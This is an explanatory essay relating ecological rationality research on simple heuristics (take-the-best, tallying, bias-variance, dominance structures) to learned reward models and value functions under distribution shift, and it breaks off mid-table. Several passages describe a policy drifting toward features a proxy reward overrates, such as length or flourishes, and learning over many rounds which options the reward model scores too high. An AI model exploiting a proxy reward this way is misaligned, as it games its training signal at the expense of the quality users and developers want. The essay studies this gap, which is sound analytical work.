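# When learned value heuristics stop being ecologically rational under distribution shift

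## What is ecological rationality, and in what sense is a learned evaluation a heuristic?

Ecological rationality is a research programme in psychology and decision theory. Its central claim is that a decision rule is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. Researchers study heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information, and try to identify the environments where these rules succeed and those where they mislead.

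Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems similarly rely on a fast evaluation, a learned score that ranks possible answers or actions without working out what would follow from each. They learn the score from one set of cases and then use it in others. Whether it remains a good guide there again depends on how well the rule fits the environment. Psychologists have studied that question for decades, although mostly with other material, such as city populations and school dropout rates.

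### From bounded to ecological rationality

The programme goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon, whose *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) described the "economic man" of traditional theory as someone with a clear and extensive knowledge of the environment, stable preferences and enough skill in computation to find the best option within reach. Real people lack most of this, so Simon proposed a theory of bounded rationality, fitted to the information and computing power that organisms have. Its best-known rule is satisficing, which means examining options one after another and taking the first that meets a preset level of aspiration. Chess shows why such shortcuts are unavoidable. To find the best move by exhaustive calculation, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe (Simon's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia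 of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry).

Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the actor's computational abilities as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) complained that most later theories kept only the first blade and equated bounded rationality with human limitations. The second blade is the ecological one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with birds. Where many insects are on plants and few are in the air, a bird that picks them off leaves does better than one that catches them in flight. In another habitat the ranking reverses, although neither bird has changed.

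In the 1970s the word "heuristic" became associated with errors in human judgement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran experiments in which people's intuitive answers broke the rules of probability and logic. In one problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time reports that a Blue cab caused an accident. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the cab was Blue is 0.15 × 0.80 divided by (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20), or about 0.41. The most common answer was 0.80, which ignores how rare Blue cabs are. Kahneman and Tversky explained such errors by mental shortcuts, including availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) and representativeness (judging by resemblance). *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes how the meaning of "heuristic" changed from a method for making computers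 smart to an explanation of why people are not smart.

Gerd Gigerenzer criticized both the norms and the explanations of this heuristics-and-biases school. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, argued that the experimenters picked a convenient statistical rule as the only correct standard and ignored the content of the problem. He also argued that their explanations were too vague to be proved wrong, since they could attribute neglect of background frequencies to representativeness and excessive weight on those frequencies to anchoring. Kahneman and Tversky answered that the biases were real, because people still made large, systematic mistakes when problems were reworded in terms of frequencies, even though the rewording made several errors much rarer. Gigerenzer accepted this and replied that the task was to predict when the mistakes occur. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos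 (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, tell the history from Gigerenzer's side and add that the older school drew its conclusions from tasks that people seldom meet outside a laboratory.

Much of this quarrel concerns only human beings, but the choice of standard also matters for machines. The heuristics-and-biases school often tested whether judgments agree with each other and with the laws of probability, whereas Gigerenzer's group counted correct inferences about a real environment. A learned evaluation that assigns each option a single number automatically passes one basic test of consistency, because it cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A, but it may still rank all three wrongly. Finding its errors requires checking its choices against a real environment, and the result will depend on which part of that environment the cases come from.

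### Cues and the rules that use them

The basic unit of the programme is the cue, an observable feature that helps someone judge something they cannot observe directly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein took the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which of two cities is larger. One of their nine cues was whether a city has a football team in the top league.

A cue's validity is the share of correct inferences among the pairs in which the cue differs between the two options. It equals R / (R + W), where R is the number of pairs in which the cue favors the correct option and W is the number in which it favors the wrong one. The cue's discrimination rate is the share of all pairs in which it differs. For the football cue, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found a validity of 0.87, and the discrimination rate was 0.30.

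A cue can score high on one measure and low on the other. Being the national capital had a validity of 1.00, since Berlin is the largest German city, but it separated only the 82 pairs that include Berlin out of 3,403, a discrimination rate of 0.02. Having a university had a validity of 0.71 and a discrimination rate of 0.51. Someone who used a single cue and guessed whenever it failed to discriminate would be right in about 51% of pairs with the capital cue and about 61% with the university cue. Both measures also depend on which pairs are being compared. If Berlin were removed from the list, the capital cue would no longer separate any pair.

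Take-the-best and tallying are rules that use cues to make choices. Gigerenzer and Goldstein illustrate them with two cities, a and b, about which a person has incomplete knowledge. The cue validities in the example are assumed.

| Cue | Validity | City a | City b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person has heard of the city | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| Cue 1 | 0.90 | positive | negative |
| Cue 2 | 0.80 | unknown | positive |
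| Cue 3 | 0.70 | negative | positive |
| Cue 4 | 0.60 | unknown | negative |
| Cue 5 | 0.51 | unknown | unknown |

Take-the-best starts with recognition. If the person has heard of only one city, they choose it. Here they have heard of both, so the procedure moves on to its three rules. The search rule is to look up cues in order of validity, starting with the highest. The stopping rule is to end the search at the first cue that discriminates, which means that one option has a positive value and the other does not. The decision rule is to choose the option with the positive value. Cue 1 discriminates, so the person chooses city a without looking up cues 2 to 5. If no cue had discriminated, they would have guessed.

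Tallying ignores differences in validity and selects the option with the most positive values. City a has two and city b has three, so tallying selects city b.

Careful rules also disagree with each other. Multiplying each positive value by its validity before adding still puts city b ahead, by 2.3 to 1.7. Subtracting the validities of the negative values as well puts city a ahead, by 1.0 to 0.8. All these procedures are defensible, and which one to trust depends on how cues and populations are related across the whole set of cities, not on the facts about these two alone.

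### Reward models and value functions

A reward model is a model trained, usually on human comparisons, to score how good an output is. Developers typically start from a language model and replace its usual output, a prediction of the next word, with a single number. People then read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

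P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the sum of −log P over all the pairs, where P is the probability the model gives to the person's choice. A pair has a large effect on training when P is close to 0 and almost none when P is close to 1.

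This procedure has a direct link to cue validity, which a deliberately small case brings out. Suppose the score consists of one yes-or-no cue multiplied by a weight w. Pairs in which both answers have the cue, or neither has it, get a probability of one half whatever w is, and so provide no information about it. In the remaining pairs the best fit is the w at which the predicted probability equals the observed share of agreement. That gives

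w = ln(v / (1 − v)),

where v is the validity of the cue. A cue as good as the football team, at 0.87, would get a weight of about 1.9. The discrimination rate determines how many pairs contribute to the estimate. A cue that never pointed the wrong way in training has no finite best weight at all: w keeps growing until a penalty on large weights, or the end of training, stops it. With several cues the weights also depend on how the cues overlap, and the simple formula no longer applies.

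The v in this derivation measures agreement with the people who compared the answers. The designers want answers that really are good, a target usually called the true reward. The learned score is a proxy reward that stands in for it. If readers tend to prefer longer answers, length will have high validity for predicting their choices even where it has low validity for predicting quality. The city experiments had no such gap because the population figures came from an almanac.

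A value function serves a different purpose. It estimates the total future reward to expect from a state, or from taking a certain action in that state. For a state s the usual definition is

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A chess program with a good value function can assess a position without playing the game to its end, which is one practical answer to Simon's problem.

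A common way to learn such a function is to correct each estimate using the next one. Suppose the current estimate for a state is 5, and the system receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state with an estimated value of 6. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the method moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. The learned values depend on both the rules of the environment and the system's later behaviour, since a strong position has little value if the player then plays badly.

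### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases on which developers trained an evaluation and the cases on which a system uses it. For example, a reward model fitted to comparisons of short factual answers may later have to score long legal memoranda. Its weights stay the same, but a cue may separate two options more or less often, point to the better one more or less often, or both. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose work Gigerenzer's group took up, had a related concern about experiments on people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted experimenters to choose test situations that represent the subject's natural environment, because performance elsewhere is a poor guide to performance there.

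A shift can come from outside the system, as when users ask new kinds of questions, or from the system itself. A policy is a system's way of choosing outputs or actions, and the base policy is the one from which developers drew the training cases. Once a system starts choosing whatever the evaluation scores highly, its outputs stop resembling those of the base policy. This is called policy-induced shift, and it can occur even when users, prompts and the outside world stay the same.

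Suppose one in ten answers from the base policy contains a certain flourish, and the reward model scores any answer with the flourish above any answer without it. A system that draws sixteen answers independently and keeps the highest-scoring one will return an answer without the flourish only if all sixteen lack it, which has a probability of 0.9 to the sixteenth power, or about 19%. The flourish therefore appears in about 81% of the answers that users see, compared with 10% of the training answers.

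For an evaluation inside a larger system, the behaviour of the rest of that system is a large part of the environment. Simon anticipated part of this in a warning, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that what we call the environment may lie partly "within the skin" of the organism.

### How far the analogy holds

A learned evaluation fits the computer science meaning of "heuristic" better than the one used in cognitive psychology. In computer science, as Ortmann and Spiliopoulos explain, a heuristic is an algorithm that finds an approximately optimal solution within reasonable limits, even if it is complex in absolute terms. Reward models and value functions clearly qualify. In cognitive psychology, a heuristic is a simple decision process. A reward model based on a large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations on every answer, and nothing in its construction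 resembles a search that stops at the first useful cue.

Speed is a weaker similarity between take-the-best and neural networks than it first appears, because they are fast in different senses. Take-the-best looks up few cues, though critics have objected that this gives no advantage to a mind that processes cues in parallel, as a neural network largely does with its input. The network is fast because it gives a score without simulating consequences. The two are more alike in needing prior learning. Take-the-best cannot start without a ranking of cues by validity, and critics also object that the usual accounts of its simplicity leave out the work of obtaining that ranking. A reward model likewise takes a lot of computation to train, but little to make each judgment afterwards.

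Any result that holds for every weighted sum of cues also holds for a reward model, to the extent that the model's scores behave like such a sum. Take-the-best makes the same choices as a weighted sum when every cue value is known to be either 1 or 0. The weights can be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in order of validity, because each weight then exceeds the sum of all the later ones. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved that tallying is a limiting case of regression. They began with a regression on the differences between two options and added the prior assumption that each weight has a known sign and lies close to zero. As they strengthened that assumption without limit, the weights shrank but their ratios approached one, and the regression turned into tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses information about how cues vary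 together, links regression to take-the-best in a similar way.

So there is no sharp boundary between a heuristic and a fitted statistical model. Parpart and colleagues proved the tallying result for linear regression, but the argument extends to a weighted sum fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, since a strong enough prior overwhelms any fixed number of comparisons. Developers do not use priors anywhere near that strong when they train reward models. The proof also does not show that a trained network weights its cues equally or in strict order.

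A network's score can be treated as a single cue without assuming anything about how the network works inside. The cue's validity is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, and its discrimination rate is close to one because two long decimal numbers rarely tie. A system that picks the output with the higher score therefore follows a one-cue rule, however complex the computation that produces the score. Because validity is defined over a particular set of pairs, it can change when the pairs change.

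Other parts of the comparison are analogy. Gigerenzer's group measured the accuracy of its rules on small data sets about cities, schools and other subjects, and those percentages can't be used to predict anything about language models. Whether a given reward model relies on a few cues also has to be tested. In a network, the effect of one feature can depend on many others. For example, length might raise the score of an essay and lower that of a greeting. When this happens, the feature has no fixed weight, so the results on weighted sums don't apply to it.

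The analogy is weakest where the environment reacts. The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted in 2003 that simple rules would survive among competitors who respond to them: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, dispute this. They point to a computer tournament in which ten strategies, from simple heuristics to the equilibrium solutions of game theory, played each other in 969 environments, and they argue that simple rules are well suited to uncertainty about what an opponent will do. But each game was played only once, so no opponent could learn which options a particular rule overrates. A policy trained against a reward model can learn this over many rounds.

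## When does a simple rule predict better than a complex model?

Simon defended shortcuts because the full calculation is often infeasible. Gigerenzer's group made the stronger claim that a rule ignoring some of the data can predict more accurately than a model using all of it, even when gathering and processing the data takes no effort. They call this a less-is-more effect. It has a standard statistical explanation, which also implies limits on where the effect can occur.

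### Bias, variance and noise

Gigerenzer and Brighton start from a standard decomposition of squared prediction error:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

If many people each draw a sample of the same size from one environment and fit the same kind of model to their sample, bias is the gap between the average of their fitted models and the truth. Variance is how widely the individual models scatter around that average. Noise is the randomness in the observations, which no model can predict.

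An invented example shows the trade-off between bias and variance. Someone is estimating a quantity whose true value is 10, and each reading has an error variance of 16. The average of n readings has no bias and a variance of 16/n. Always answering 9, whatever the readings, gives a squared bias of 1 and no variance. With four readings, the average has an expected squared error of 4, so the fixed answer is better. The two are equal at sixteen readings, and beyond that the average is better. The fixed answer also has to be close to the truth. Always answering 2 would give a squared error of 64, which is worse than the expected squared error of 16 from a single reading.

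In Gigerenzer and Brighton's own example, the true daily temperature of an invented place follows a cubic curve over the year. They took 30 noisy observations and fitted polynomials of rising degree. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and each further degree lets the curve bend once more. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, by Brighton and Gigerenzer, adds that the polynomials ranged from degree 1 to degree 10 and that the measurement error had a variance of 4, so a typical reading was off by about two degrees Fahrenheit. Degrees 1 and 2 had substantial bias because they can't take the shape of a cubic. From degree 3 upwards the bias was zero, but the variance grew with every degree because the more flexible curves bent to follow the measurement errors. Degree 3 predicted best. Degree 2 predicted better than degree 10, even though only degree 10, of the two, could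 have reproduced the true curve.

London's real temperatures in 2000 gave a similar result. Each increase in the polynomial's degree, up to 12, improved the fit to the sampled days, but a degree-4 polynomial best predicted the other days.

A model that is biased in this sense can err in both directions. For example, a straight line fitted to a year of temperatures is too high in winter and too low in summer.

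### The contests

In the 1970s Robyn Dawes and other psychologists found that sums of cues with equal or even random weights predicted almost as well as multiple regression, and sometimes better. Multiple regression is the usual method for estimating the best weight for each cue. The comparison was slightly unfair to regression, because the researchers tested only regression on fresh data.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with 20 data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook. Every task was a paired comparison, such as judging which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They used cross-validation, fitting each method on one part of the data and scoring it on the rest. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that regression fitted the known cases better than tallying did but predicted new ones less well, and that take-the-best predicted new cases best.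 Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per inference, compared with 7.7 for tallying and regression. Experienced decision theorists, asked at talks to guess the outcome, had expected take-the-best to be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than regression.

Linear regression is a fairly weak benchmark, so in 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger methods on the German cities problem. These were a three-layer neural network, two methods that base predictions on a new case's similarity to stored examples, and C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best predicted as well as or better than all of them when the training sample contained at most 40% of the cases. With larger samples, the complex methods predicted better.

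However, Chater's group scored every method on the full set of cases, including the ones it had trained on, which favours methods that memorise. A program that memorised 80% of the cases and tossed a coin for the rest would score 90% on the full set but 50% on new cases. Henry Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 with cross-validation, and take-the-best beat every rival at every sample size. An analysis of the 20 earlier data sets showed that the result for the cities was typical.

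The largest comparison gives a more modest result. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann collected 63 data sets on subjects from medicine to sport, each with 13 to 601 objects. When they trained each method on half the objects and tested it on pairs from the other half, the mean accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision trees (CART) | 74.6% |
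| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Single best cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Here regression comes first and tallying last, reversing their 1999 order, though only 2.2 points separate them. The choice of regression model probably explains part of the difference from 1999. Şimşek and Buckmann required their regression to make the same choice whichever option came first, and they dropped the weakest cues when there were fewer comparisons than cues. Logistic regression with that symmetry is in effect the Bradley-Terry formula applied to a weighted sum of cues, so the method most like a reward model did best once it had half the data.

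The order changed again with very few comparisons. Şimşek and Buckmann added training pairs one at a time, never using an object twice, and tallying was generally the most accurate method at the start. Tallying needs little evidence because it has to learn only which way each cue points. Suppose a cue is right in 80% of the pairs in which it differs. A learner who has seen one such pair, and assumes the cue always points the way it did there, has the direction right with probability 0.8. The learner then has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, chance of judging the next such pair correctly. Going by the majority of three pairs raises this to about 74%, and five pairs give about 77%, close to the maximum of 80%. Şimşek and Buckmann calculate that one informative comparison always gives at least 83% of the accuracy a cue can ever provide.

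### When equal weights are good enough

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had worked out in 1975 when equal weights hold their own against regression. Gigerenzer and Brighton list three conditions:

- A linear model explains at most about half of the variation in whatever is being predicted (R² ≤ 0.5).
- There are no more than ten objects per cue.
- The cues correlate with each other.

The first two conditions describe noisy data and scarce data, and estimated weights have high variance in both. The German cities data set meets the second condition even before anyone sets cases aside for testing, because it has 83 cities and nine cues, or 9.2 cities per cue.

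The third condition is that the cues are strongly correlated. When two cues usually agree, it is hard to estimate how much weight each one deserves. In a regression with two cues whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), which is more than fivefold at a correlation of 0.9. The first cue may get nearly all the weight in one sample and the second cue nearly all of it in the next. The sum of the two weights is much more stable, so a rule that splits it evenly loses little accuracy and avoids these swings.

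These conditions can't be checked directly for a reward model, because nobody has a list of its cues. The evidence about a cue comes from the pairs in which it differs. In a training set of 100,000 comparisons, a cue that differs in one pair out of 5,000 differs in only 20 pairs. If the cue's true validity is 0.7, the formula from the previous section gives it a weight of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, but an estimate from 20 pairs has a standard error of about 0.49. A 95% interval around the true weight would run from slightly below zero to about 1.8, so even the sign of the estimate is uncertain. This is an inference from the formula for a single cue, and a network that shares information between related features may do better. It suggests that large preference data sets can contain too little data on some features, mainly those that were rare among the base policy's answers.

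### Two environments that reverse the ranking

Take-the-best ranks cues by their validity over all pairs. Its greedy variant also accounts for overlap between cues, by picking the most valid cue, setting aside every pair that cue decides, and recalculating the validities on the remaining pairs before picking the next. The greedy order fits known data better. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared both methods in two artificial environments, where they knew the truth and could therefore measure bias and variance separately.

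In the binary environment, the objects are the numbers from 0 to 63, and the six cues are their binary digits. The cue weights are noncompensatory, meaning that each digit counts for more than all the later ones combined. Take-the-best, which decides on the first digit that differs, therefore has the correct form for this environment and makes no mistakes when given all the data. When given only samples, however, it did worse than the greedy variant.

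The validities explain why. Over all pairs, the validity of the cue in position i works out as 1/2 + 1/2ⁱ.

| Cue | Validity over all pairs | Validity where all earlier cues tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The last two cues in take-the-best have validities of 0.53 and 0.52, so estimates from a small sample will often put them in the wrong order. The greedy variant's order is easier to estimate because at each step the best cue has a validity of 1.00 among the remaining pairs and the next best has 0.75, although the number of remaining pairs falls by about half each time.

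The Guttman environment, named after the psychologist Louis Guttman's attitude scales, reverses this. Every cue that differs between two objects points to the right answer, and the cues form a staircase. With five objects and five cues, it looks like this.

| | Object A | Object B | Object C | Object D | Object E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cue 1 | no | no | no | no | yes |
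| Cue 2 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cue 3 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cue 4 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cue 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose the training sample contains only A, C and E. Take-the-best finds that each of cues 1 to 4 was right whenever it differed between two items, and it stores the direction of all four. The greedy variant might pick cue 4, which separates A from the others, and then cue 2, which separates C from E. It then has no pairs left to separate, so it has no evidence about cue 3. If the next question is whether B or C is larger, only cue 3 distinguishes them, so take-the-best gets it right and the greedy variant has to guess. This mechanism is a reconstruction, because Gigerenzer and Brighton give no such explanation for their error curves, but it agrees with their finding that take-the-best predicts better here and that the whole difference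 is variance. Bias played almost no part in either environment.

Real data resemble the second case more often. In 35 of the 63 data sets in Şimşek and Buckmann's collection, the plain validity order was better than the greedy order at some sample sizes and never worse. The greedy order had that advantage in four. There was no difference in 22, and in the remaining two, each order was better at some sample sizes.

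### Would a well-regularised model close the gap?

Few statisticians would fit an unrestricted regression to twenty cases. They would regularise it, which means adding a penalty that holds the weights down unless the data strongly support them. Ridge regression, a common version, minimises

sum of squared errors + θ × sum of squared weights,

where θ sets the strength of the penalty. With a single cue that differs in n pairs, the penalty multiplies the ordinary estimate by n / (n + θ). If θ is 20, the weight shrinks by half when n is 20 and by only 1% when n is 2,000. The restriction fades as evidence comes in, whereas tallying keeps its equal weights however much evidence there is.

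Parpart and colleagues argued that discarding information is rarely, if ever, the best policy. On Czerlinski's 20 data sets, they tested models with a range of penalties between ordinary regression and tallying. A model with an intermediate penalty predicted best in all 20, at every training size. They also found that much of regression's handicap comes from having to learn the direction of each cue. Ordinary regression beat tallying when the models were given the directions in advance, but less-is-more effects returned when the models had to learn them. On house prices, take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

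The objection refutes the idea that simplicity is an advantage in itself. It does not refute the ecological claim, because a penalty helps only if it suits the environment, and the optimality that Parpart and colleagues describe holds only for a correctly specified model. They also scored every penalty strength on the test comparisons. This shows that a better setting exists, but a forecaster would have to find it from the training data alone. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite ridge regression as an example of their own principle, since it accepts some bias in exchange for a larger reduction in variance.

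The two approaches can also be combined. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, kept the one-cue decision rule but averaged over the possible cue orders and directions, weighted by how well each explained the training data. This version beat logistic regression on three of four data sets. On the fourth, a large set of car mileage data, regression predicted better at every training size except the smallest.

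Reward models are complex compared with simple rules, but their size alone does not determine their variance. In *The bias bias*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) warn against equating a model's complexity with its number of parameters, because the model's form and the range of values its parameters can take also matter. Developers also regularise reward models, for instance by penalising large weights or stopping training early, which can reduce variance. Researchers could check the variance directly by training several reward models on different samples of comparisons from the same source and measuring how often they disagree about which of two answers is better.

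### Scarce data and changed environments

All the contests between take-the-best, tallying and their rivals drew the training and test cases from the same collection. Cross-validation of this kind checks a model on a new sample from the same design. *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2000) proposes a harder test, the generalization criterion, which checks the model on a new design. Only this harder test resembles distribution shift. The decomposition of error is also limited to one population, since variance measures how much a model's predictions depend on which sample it got from that population.

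Some business studies come closer to testing the effect of distribution shift because they use later data. Brighton and Gigerenzer describe one on predicting which shop and airline customers were still active. A statistical model fitted to 40 weeks of purchases predicted the next 40 weeks with an accuracy of 75% for clothing, 74% for air travel and 77% for music. The managers' rule, which classifies customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for a set number of months, scored 83%, 77% and 77%. Customers may have changed their habits between the two periods, but the study does not separate the effect of such changes from that of errors in estimating the model's parameters. Brighton and Gigerenzer attribute the result to the rule's low variance.

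Gigerenzer and Brighton recommend simple rules for a world in which "the future may change in unforeseen ways". Their contests support simple rules for small samples but did not test them in a changed environment, where low variance is no protection. For example, a curve fitted to London's temperatures puts the warmest days around July, which is midwinter in Sydney. The curve would be wrong by half a year there, and a low-variance model would make the same mistake with almost any sample of London days.

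## Which structures let a rough evaluation choose as a full one would?

Tallying and take-the-best use crude weights, yet in Şimşek and Buckmann's comparison they came within about two percentage points of regression. Part of the reason is their low variance. The rest is that crude and exact weights lead to the same choice in many pairs of options.

The standard here is a linear evaluation, a weighted sum of cues. Its choice between options A and B depends only on the sign of

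S = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ,

where wᵢ is the weight of cue i and dᵢ is A's value on that cue minus B's. A positive S selects A and a negative S selects B. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes nothing. If two cues have weights of 0.2 and 0.1, it is enough to know that both count in favour and that the first counts double. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, asked how often even less knowledge than this would do.

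Some evaluations of AI systems are linear by design. In rubric-based evaluation, a language model checks an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing judges of this kind typically weight every criterion equally, which makes them tallying rules. For reward models, the linear standard is only an approximation.

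### Three guarantees of agreement

Option A simply dominates option B if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. All the weights can be made positive by reversing any cue that counts against an option. Then no term in S is negative and at least one is positive, so S is positive and the linear rule picks A. Because only the signs of the weights matter, tallying also picks A, and so does take-the-best with its cues in any order.

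Cumulative dominance also requires the order of the weights. Number the cues from the heaviest to the lightest, and let Dᵢ be the running total d₁ + … + dᵢ. Option A cumulatively dominates B if no running total is negative and at least one is positive. Rearranging the sum gives

S = (w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + … + wₖDₖ.

If the weights are positive and decreasing, every multiplier in this expression is positive, so S is positive too.

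Şimşek illustrates this with two piles of US coins. The first has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the second has 3, 5 and 1. The first pile has fewer fifty-cent coins, so it doesn't simply dominate the second. But its running totals are 6, 10 and 12, against 3, 8 and 9, so anyone who knows which coins are worth more can tell that the first pile is worth more. The piles are worth $8.20 and $5.60, and the rearranged formula gives the same difference: 0.50 × 3 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = $2.60.

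No weaker condition would be enough for someone who knows only the signs and the order. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice* (Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth, 2006) gives a short proof of this result, which dates from 1985. Suppose A does at least as well as B under every set of non-increasing weights. One such set puts all the weight on the first cue, so D₁ can't be negative. Another splits the weight equally between the first two cues, so D₂ can't be negative, and so on down the list.

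Noncompensatory weights, each larger than all the later ones combined, also guarantee agreement if the cues are yes-or-no. The first cue on which the options differ then decides the choice, because the later cues can subtract at most the sum of their own weights. The guarantee fails for cues that can take larger values. For example, the dollar values of one-dollar, fifty-cent and ten-cent coins are noncompensatory weights, but three fifty-cent coins are worth more than a one-dollar coin.

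### How common are these structures?

Şimşek looked for these structures in 51 data sets on subjects from biology to sport, each with 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 attributes. Şimşek fitted the linear rule by regularised regression, leaving out the pair to be compared each time. The rule chose correctly in 79% of pairs on average. When Şimşek repeated the analysis with yes-or-no cues, made by splitting each numeric attribute at its median, the average fell to 74%.

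| | Numeric data, mean | Numeric data, range | Binary data, mean | Binary data, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with simple dominance | 25% | 0–91% | 51% | 7–100% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 58% | 11–94% | 87% | 61–100% |
| Pairs where the first differing cue agrees with the linear rule | 83% | 49–99% | 93% | 77–100% |
| Fitted rules with noncompensatory weights | – | – | 17% | 0–100% |

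The dominance figures include pairs that tie on every cue. They leave out pairs that come close to dominance, such as one in which nine cues out of ten favour the same option. When Şimşek added pairs where the linear rule had an estimated probability of at least 99% of choosing the favoured option, cumulative dominance rose from 58% to 74% on numeric data.

The last two rows of the table show that fewer than 1% of the fitted rules had noncompensatory weights in 32 of the 51 data sets, yet on binary data the first differing cue agreed with the full rule in 93% of pairs. Noncompensatory weights guarantee agreement on every possible pair, but even without them, the first differing cue disagrees with the full rule only when enough lesser cues oppose it.

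Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, examined choices between two options described by three yes-or-no cues. The eight possible combinations of values make 28 pairs. Simple dominance settles 19 of them, and the order of the weights settles another eight. In the remaining pair, one option has only the heaviest cue and the other has only the two lighter ones. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which are far from noncompensatory, the first differing cue gives the wrong answer only in that pair.

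The same count for longer lists of cues gives these shares.

| Number of yes-or-no cues | Settled by signs alone | Settled by signs and order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 96% |
| 5 | 43% | 87% |
| 10 | 11% | 67% |

Baucells Alibés and colleagues found the same pattern in their probability models. As they added attributes, simple dominance quickly became rare, while cumulative dominance declined slowly. Both were more common when the attributes were positively correlated, so that an option with one good feature tended to have others. Such correlation probably explains why simple dominance averaged 51% in Şimşek's binary data, even though some of those data sets had many attributes.

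However, Şimşek did not compare the 51 data sets with randomly generated ones. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the study, asked for that comparison and also doubted that the data sets represent decisions people typically make. Şimşek also took the signs and order of the cues from the fitted linear rule, so the figures show how well a shortcut could imitate that rule if it had the right signs and order. A shortcut that has to learn them may do worse. The order also depends on the units. Measuring an answer's length in hundreds of words instead of single words makes its weight a hundred times larger and can move length to the top of the order, so Şimşek rescaled every attribute to run from 0 to 1. *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (2016) reports the same structures in the video game Tetris.

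*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the nearest figures for chatbots. Each pair of answers had a separate preference label for each objective, and the paper reports how often those labels conflicted. In HelpSteer, a data set about helpfulness, they conflicted in 12% of pairs with three objectives, 16% with four and 18% with five. In BeaverTails, a data set of safety-related questions, the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in 54% of pairs.

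If the labels were independent, five objectives would conflict in 94% of pairs and two objectives in 50%. The HelpSteer objectives therefore mostly move together, while helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails are slightly opposed. These objectives are judgments of quality, not the features that a reward model picks up from the text, so the figures don't directly measure dominance among a reward model's cues. They do suggest that dominance is much more common for some kinds of question than for others.

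### Two chatbot answers

An invented example shows which errors in the weights matter. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of four yes-or-no cues. Being factually correct counts 5, being complete counts 3, having clear headings counts 2 and having a friendly tone counts 1. Answer A is correct and complete but has no headings and a curt tone. Answer B is complete but wrong, and it comes in three drafts:

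- Draft 1 has no headings and a curt tone.
- Draft 2 adds headings.
- Draft 3 adds headings and a friendly closing line.

A beats drafts 1, 2 and 3 by 5, 3 and 2 points respectively. It has simple dominance over draft 1 and cumulative dominance over draft 2, because the running totals of the differences with draft 2 are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Against draft 3 the last total falls to −1, so the choice depends on the sizes of the weights. The table shows what an evaluation would choose with various learned weights, listed in the order correct, complete, headings, tone.

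| Learned weights | Error | Against draft 1 | Against draft 2 | Against draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
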